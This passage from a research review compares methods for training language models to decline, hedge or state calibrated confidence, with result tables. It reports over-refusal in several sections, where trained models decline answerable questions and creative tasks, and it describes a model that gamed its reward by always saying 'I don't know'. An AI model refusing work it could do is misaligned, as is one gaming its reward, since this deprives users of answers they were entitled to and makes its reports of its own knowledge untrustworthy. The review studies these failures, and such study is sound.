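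Kang and colleagues note that the hypothesis applies to entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. Their cutoffs classify some partly familiar questions as unfamiliar. On TriviaQA, a question that the pretrained model got right five times in twelve received the target "I don't know". This is sensible if the model should answer only when it is at least 60% confident, but it loses useful answers if errors do little harm. On MMLU, the cutoff corresponds to a probability of about 70% for the correct letter, so the model would already have chosen the right option for some of the "unfamiliar" questions.

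Partly familiar questions also make the labels harder to learn. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct's representations of MMLU questions labelled "I don't know" overlapped heavily with those of questions that kept their answers. Two questions can therefore have almost the same representation even though the model is trained to answer one and say "I don't know" to the other. According to the paper, this conflict causes over-refusal, because the model extends "I don't know" to similar questions it could have answered.

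## Trials of training methods for hedging and calibrated confidence

A model can learn to decline unfamiliar questions if its training targets or rewards favour declining. Researchers have tried three main ways of doing this, which differ in what a developer has to prepare and in how the trained model shows doubt:

| Method | What the model learns from | What the developer needs | How the model shows doubt |
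|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | "I don't know" in place of answers it lacks | Questions with known answers, and repeated samples from the model | Declines |
| Knowledge-aligned targets | Responses without the claims it lacks | A test of what the model knows, usually claim by claim | Says less, and sometimes declines |
| Confidence rewards | Scores for its answers and its stated doubt | Questions with known answers, and many sampled responses | States a probability or flags doubt |

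Any of these methods can fail by training the model to hedge only on questions like those in its training data, or to hedge on questions it could have answered.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the Unknown half of their training examples, accuracy on answered questions at early stopping rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of the time. As shares of all the test questions, the results were:

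| Target for Unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

After relabelling, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is 36.3% of all questions. Relabelling removed wrong answers on 34.6% of all questions and right answers on 6.7%, so about one refusal in six replaced a right answer. Refusing as often but at random would have removed right answers on 17.8%. If a right answer scores 1 and a refusal 0, relabelling gives the higher total whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.19.

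The test questions covered the same twelve relations as the training data, so this result doesn't show whether the model would also decline appropriately on other subjects.

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, is a more general version of relabelling. It estimates which questions a model can answer and trains the model to answer those and abstain on the rest. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, applied it to the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They put trivia questions to the model and, in a separate prompt, asked whether it knew the answer. From the replies they calculated

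$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, $F$ is the share of incorrectly answered questions that it claimed to know, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a z-score. If the model claims knowledge equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, $d'$ is 0.

R-Tuning raised average precision, the measure it was designed to improve, from 14.7% to 92.8%. But $d'$ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, so the model became more likely to claim it knew the answer when it got the question wrong than when it got it right. Its accuracy also fell, from 43.0% to 21.2%. The model's claims about whether it knew the answer matched whether it was correct on 78.5% of questions, up from 60.4%, but a model with that accuracy could have matched on 78.8% by always saying it didn't know.

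Perhaps R-Tuning taught the model to express doubt in one response format, and the skill didn't carry over to a separate yes-or-no question. The test covered only one small model, and larger ones may do better.

### Removing claims the model doesn't know

For long responses, Becker and colleagues used 3,468 prompts from the Open Assistant project to compare four ways of fitting the training targets to a model's knowledge.

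FLAME, an earlier method, replaces the human response with one from the pretrained model whenever the prompt calls for facts. UNIT-cut, also earlier, keeps the human response but deletes claims to which the model gives a low probability. Becker and colleagues added two of their own.

Evidence Rewrite starts from the pretrained model's own response:

1. The model answers the prompt and then expands its answer.
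2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new response from the supported claims, or a refusal if too few remain.

Recall Rewrite starts from the human response. The pretrained model answers five questions about each factual claim, each question twice, as in the experiment that varied the share of known claims. GPT-5-mini then removes the claims that the pretrained model can't recall consistently, or writes a refusal if too little remains. It keeps opinions and other parts that need no factual knowledge.

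The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and asked for biographies of 500 people. The numbers of unsupported claims below follow from the published percentages:

| Training responses | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,830 | 34.0% |
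| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,140 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but the model declined to write half the biographies and made half as many supported claims. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims while keeping almost all the supported ones and causing no extra refusals. It also requires fewer resources, because it needs only the model's own probabilities to decide which claims to delete. UNIT-cut may be the better choice for a developer who wants informative answers.

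FLAME didn't help, probably because the pretrained model's responses contain false claims and fine-tuning teaches the model to repeat them. Kang and colleagues also trained their conservative reward model on a model's own responses, but they labeled the false claims as false.

Becker and colleagues also report a score that treats every refusal as fully accurate. On biographies, it rose from 34.1 with human responses to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite. The biographies that the Recall Rewrite model wrote averaged about 52, so more than half of the increase came from counting refusals as fully accurate.

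The training data were general conversations, so the improvement carried over to a different task. It also appeared on 500 entities, about half of them without a Wikipedia page, from fields such as computing, finance and geography. Recall Rewrite raised the supported share on these entities from 76.6% to 84.2%, and the model declined 55 requests instead of 2. OLMo 3 7B showed the same pattern on biographies, where the supported share rose from 37.3% to 47.3% and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

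### How many refusals are unnecessary

The ordinary model fabricated claims about most of the people the Recall Rewrite model declined to write about. Among the more varied entities, though, the Recall Rewrite model also declined some well-known ones.

UnknownBench gives a better measure of over-refusal because half its questions are answerable. The unanswerable ones rest on false premises, ask about invented concepts, or are real questions with a noun replaced by something that doesn't exist. The published precision and recall give the share of each half that the models refused:

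| Type of unanswerable question | Human responses: unanswerable / answerable refused | UNIT-cut: unanswerable / answerable refused | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable / answerable refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% / 12% | 59% / 17% | 64% / 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% / 12% | 38% / 14% | 66% / 27% |
| Replaced noun | 51% / 24% | 62% / 32% | 79% / 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled refusals of answerable questions in all three tests. In the false-premise test, the added refusals outweighed the benefit, and the share of questions handled correctly fell from 72.6% to 70.8%. That share rose by 3.8 points on invented concepts and by 2.6 points on replaced nouns. Some refusals of answerable questions may still be appropriate, since a small model may never have learned the answer.

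The Recall Rewrite model also refused some tasks that need few facts. On an instruction-following test, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. These refusals account for the whole drop in its score on that test, from 57.5% to 54.3%. Its average score across tests of coding, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions was only 0.9 points lower than the ordinary model's.

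Recall Rewrite takes a lot of work to prepare. A response with twelve factual claims needs 60 questions, 120 answers from the pretrained model and 120 checks of those answers. Another pretrained model would need its own set of answers. Becker and colleagues consider Recall Rewrite more useful for diagnosis than as a complete method for large training sets.

### Penalising confidence in doubtful claims

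Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, leave the training responses unchanged and alter the loss. Each sentence in a response gets a risk score from 0 to 1 for how poorly supported its facts are, and it inherits a higher score from any sentence it depends on. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t\,\bigl[-\ln(1-p_t)\bigr]$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability for target token $t$, $N$ is the number of tokens in factual statements, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight $\alpha_t$ is the sentence's risk score when the penalty applies and 0 when it doesn't. At a probability of 90%, the bracketed term is 2.30, compared with 0.69 at 50%, so the penalty mostly affects confident predictions.

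The penalty applies only when the target token is already the model's most probable token and would remain so after PRISM shifted some of its probability to other tokens. When a fact is new to the model, the target usually isn't the most probable token, so the penalty has no effect until the model has begun to learn the fact. The condition can also exempt the riskiest claims. If a target has a probability of 90% and the next most probable token has 5%, the penalty stops applying once the risk score exceeds about 0.63.

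PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Average scores for general abilities also rose at least slightly. But when Xu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on Qwen3-4B, the factual average stayed between 73.7 and 74.5, close to the 74.0 from ordinary fine-tuning.

These tests provide little evidence about recall from memory. In two of them, the models answered trivia questions with five retrieved passages in the prompt, and the third measured whether a response agreed with a supplied text. Xu and colleagues didn't measure refusals or stated confidence, so PRISM may have helped models use documents better without making them hedge more.

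NOVA, which removes whole training examples that seem unfamiliar to the model, raised the average factuality score for both Qwen models but lowered it by 4.3 points for Llama. Restricting training to familiar material therefore doesn't reliably make a model more accurate.

### Why a Brier-type reward favours honesty

Developers can train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, instead of deciding in advance which questions it should decline. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. A model that states confidence $p$ receives a reward of $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one.

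If the answer has a chance $\pi$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\pi(2p-p^2)-(1-\pi)p^2 = 2\pi p-p^2=\pi^2-(p-\pi)^2$$

The last term is zero when $p=\pi$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting the true chance. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27.

This reward is the same as giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score. Without that point, a model could get the best possible score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. With it, that strategy earns 0, which is less than the $\pi^2$ the model can earn with an honest answer.

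Park and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice. When they rewarded a model only for correctly reporting whether it knew the answer, it learned to answer every question with "I don't know" and to report that it didn't know.

Other confidence rewards don't necessarily favour probabilities that match how often a model is right. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, add a term that makes a model's token probabilities more concentrated on right responses and more spread out on wrong ones. If the probabilities start out equally spread out on both, the term on balance pushes the model towards certainty when 60% of its responses to a question are right, and towards maximum doubt when 40% are. The term has a small weight, so other parts of training may limit this effect. They report higher accuracy than competing methods across eleven question sets, eight of them absent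 from the training data, but accuracy doesn't show whether the probabilities are well calibrated.

### What the reward did to stated confidence

Before training, the version of Llama 3 8B that Guo and colleagues used stated an average confidence of about 0.93 on right answers and 0.84 on wrong ones. It gave more than 50% confidence to about 90% of its wrong answers. After training, it did so for only 3.5% of them, and its accuracy over the five question sets rose slightly, from 35.4% to 38.0%. Average confidence overall follows from the other figures in the table:

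| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 14% | 39% | 21% | 23% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28% | 70% | 34% | 44% |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 53% | 29% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 58% | 43% | 50% |
| TriviaQA | 68% | 55% | 33% | 48% |

On every dataset, the trained model was more confident when right than when wrong, and the gap was wider than before training. But it was 21 points underconfident on TriviaQA, the easiest dataset, and 16 points overconfident on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A user who rejected every answer below 50% confidence would lose many correct trivia answers.

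Guo and colleagues also report calibration errors of 0.036 and 0.049 for the trained model, much lower than the average of 0.119 across separate question sets. Mixing the sets may explain part of the difference, because underconfidence on one set can cancel overconfidence on another.

Supervised training produced some of the same benefit. Two methods that taught the model to reproduce target confidences cut the share of wrong answers that had more than 50% confidence from 88.5% to 7–9%. But the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.5% to 21–22%, whereas the reward raised it to 27.4%.

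The reward also worked on Qwen2.5 7B, with a calibration error of 0.039, but that model mostly stated low confidence. Since it got only 21% of the questions right, low confidence was often appropriate. This result doesn't show that the model would state high enough confidence on easier questions.

A system can also use a model's stated confidence to decide when to search. The trained Llama model searched on 48% of questions and got 41.6% exactly right, compared with 28.4% for the original model when it searched every time. Training had also changed the model, so the timing of searches doesn't explain all of the improvement. This approach still avoids some of the harm of over-refusal, because the system searches when an answer is doubtful instead of refusing.

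### Flagging doubt during an answer

Guo and colleagues trained a separate model to insert a short marker of uncertainty while working out its answer. It received 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. The marker pays when

$$3.5\pi > 5\pi-2(1-\pi),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi<0.57$$

The model should therefore flag any answer with less than a 57% chance of being right. Its 11,000 training prompts resembled TriviaQA questions, so the other question sets test whether flagging carries over. The shares below follow from the published results:

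| Question set | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56% | 72% | 23% |
| Natural Questions | 41% | 67% | 42% |
| HotpotQA | 28% | 82% | 42% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 26% | 74% | 17% |
| MuSiQue | 7% | 95% | 85% |

The model also flagged doubt on the other sets, but often less selectively than on trivia. On MuSiQue, it flagged almost every answer. Only 7% of its answers there were right, so this was close to the best strategy under the reward, but it made the marker nearly useless for picking out the right answers.

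Training the marker takes much less human and outside-model effort than preparing Recall Rewrite. A simple program graded the short answers, and Guo and colleagues trained on two GPUs, though applying the same reward to biographies would take more effort.

### Training a model to say whether it knows

Park and colleagues trained models on the separate question they had used to test R-Tuning: "Do you know the answer to the following question?" The model earned one point for answering the trivia question correctly and one if its yes or no matched whether that answer was correct. They used an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores them all, and moves the model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored best.

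On TriviaQA, $d'$ rose for all five open models they trained. For the three Qwen2.5 models, the published totals also show how often each claimed to know an answer, before and after training:

| Model | Claimed to know, when right | Claimed to know, when wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| 3B | 23% → 71% | 15% → 31% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| 7B | 48% → 81% | 24% → 47% | 0.64 → 0.94 |

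All three models became better at separating what they knew from what they didn't, but only the smallest became more cautious. Before training, the other two claimed to know less than they did. Afterward, they claimed to know the answers to about twice as large a share of the questions they got wrong, a change that $d'$ alone does not show.

Although the models had trained only on TriviaQA, $d'$ also rose on three other sets of factual questions. On Natural Questions, the 3B model's $d'$ rose from 0.34 to 0.84. Yet its claims about whether it knew the answer now matched its results on only 62% of those questions, down from 83%. These figures imply that it had claimed to know about 8% of the questions it got wrong, and now claimed to know about 40%. Always saying it didn't know would have matched on 77%. As with the trivia-trained probes, the ranking of questions by confidence carried over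 to new questions better than the cutoff for claiming to know the answer.

The same happened across languages. The 1.5B model's $d'$ rose in Chinese, Korean and Spanish after training in English. But in Chinese, its claims about whether it knew the answer matched its results on only 8% of questions, so it must have claimed to know the answers to more than 90% of the questions it got wrong.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the skill extends to newly taught facts. They fine-tuned the 1.5B model on questions about fictional events, which it then answered with 52% accuracy, and used only TriviaQA to train it to report its knowledge. Its $d'$ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and they conclude that the model had learned to consult its new knowledge.

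That conclusion is doubtful. After training, the model answered 51.1% of the fictional questions correctly, so if it had always denied knowing the answer, its claims would have matched its performance on 48.9% of them. Its actual claims matched on 49.0%. With a positive $d'$, that match rate is possible only if the model denied knowing the answer to nearly every question, including the half it could answer. The improvement in $d'$ is therefore based on very few claims to know, and in ordinary use the model would be severely underconfident about what it had just learned.

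The evidence is better for a new response format. The researchers put the trivia questions in a prompt that allowed "I don't know", which they had never used in training. If every "I don't know" counts as a match, the published figures imply these results for the 3B model:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| After training | 41% | 22% | 37% |

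The model gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Some of its refusals were unnecessary, though, because it got 51% right when the prompt didn't mention declining. The option to decline therefore lowered its share of right answers by ten points, compared with less than one point before training.

### Better calibration without better discrimination

A method can make confidence fit average accuracy without making the model much better at recognising which answers are wrong. Park and colleagues showed this by applying the calibration training of Kapoor and colleagues to the same Qwen models:

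| Model | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after | AUROC after evolution training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.80 → 0.08 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 3B | 0.73 → 0.02 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 7B | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.75 |

Calibration training nearly eliminated the calibration error but raised AUROC by only three or four points.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also improved discrimination, raising $d'$ to 0.70 for the 1.5B model and 0.87 for the 3B model, compared with 0.93 and 1.02 for the evolution strategy. Supervised training reached only 0.40 on the 1.5B model. The choice of what to reward seems to account for much of the gain.

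### Caution in released models

Apart from the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, these trials used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They don't show which methods, if any, developers use in their main products, though tests of released models show that later training can increase refusals.

OLMo 3 7B is especially informative because its developers published versions from several training stages. In the biography test by Becker and colleagues, the version after supervised fine-tuning declined 9 of 500 requests, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After training on preferences between paired responses, it declined 200 requests, and 45.7% of its claims were supported. After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, these figures rose to 229 and 51.8%. The official chat version of Qwen 3 4B declined 243 requests, nearly as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but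 made more than twice as many supported claims.

Larger commercial models still differ in which mistake they make more often. Park and colleagues put the same trivia questions to three models from late 2025, and their totals give these shares:

| Model | Claimed to know, when wrong | Denied knowing, when right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 16% |

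Claude Sonnet 4.5 overclaimed least, but it also denied knowing about one in six of the answers it got right.
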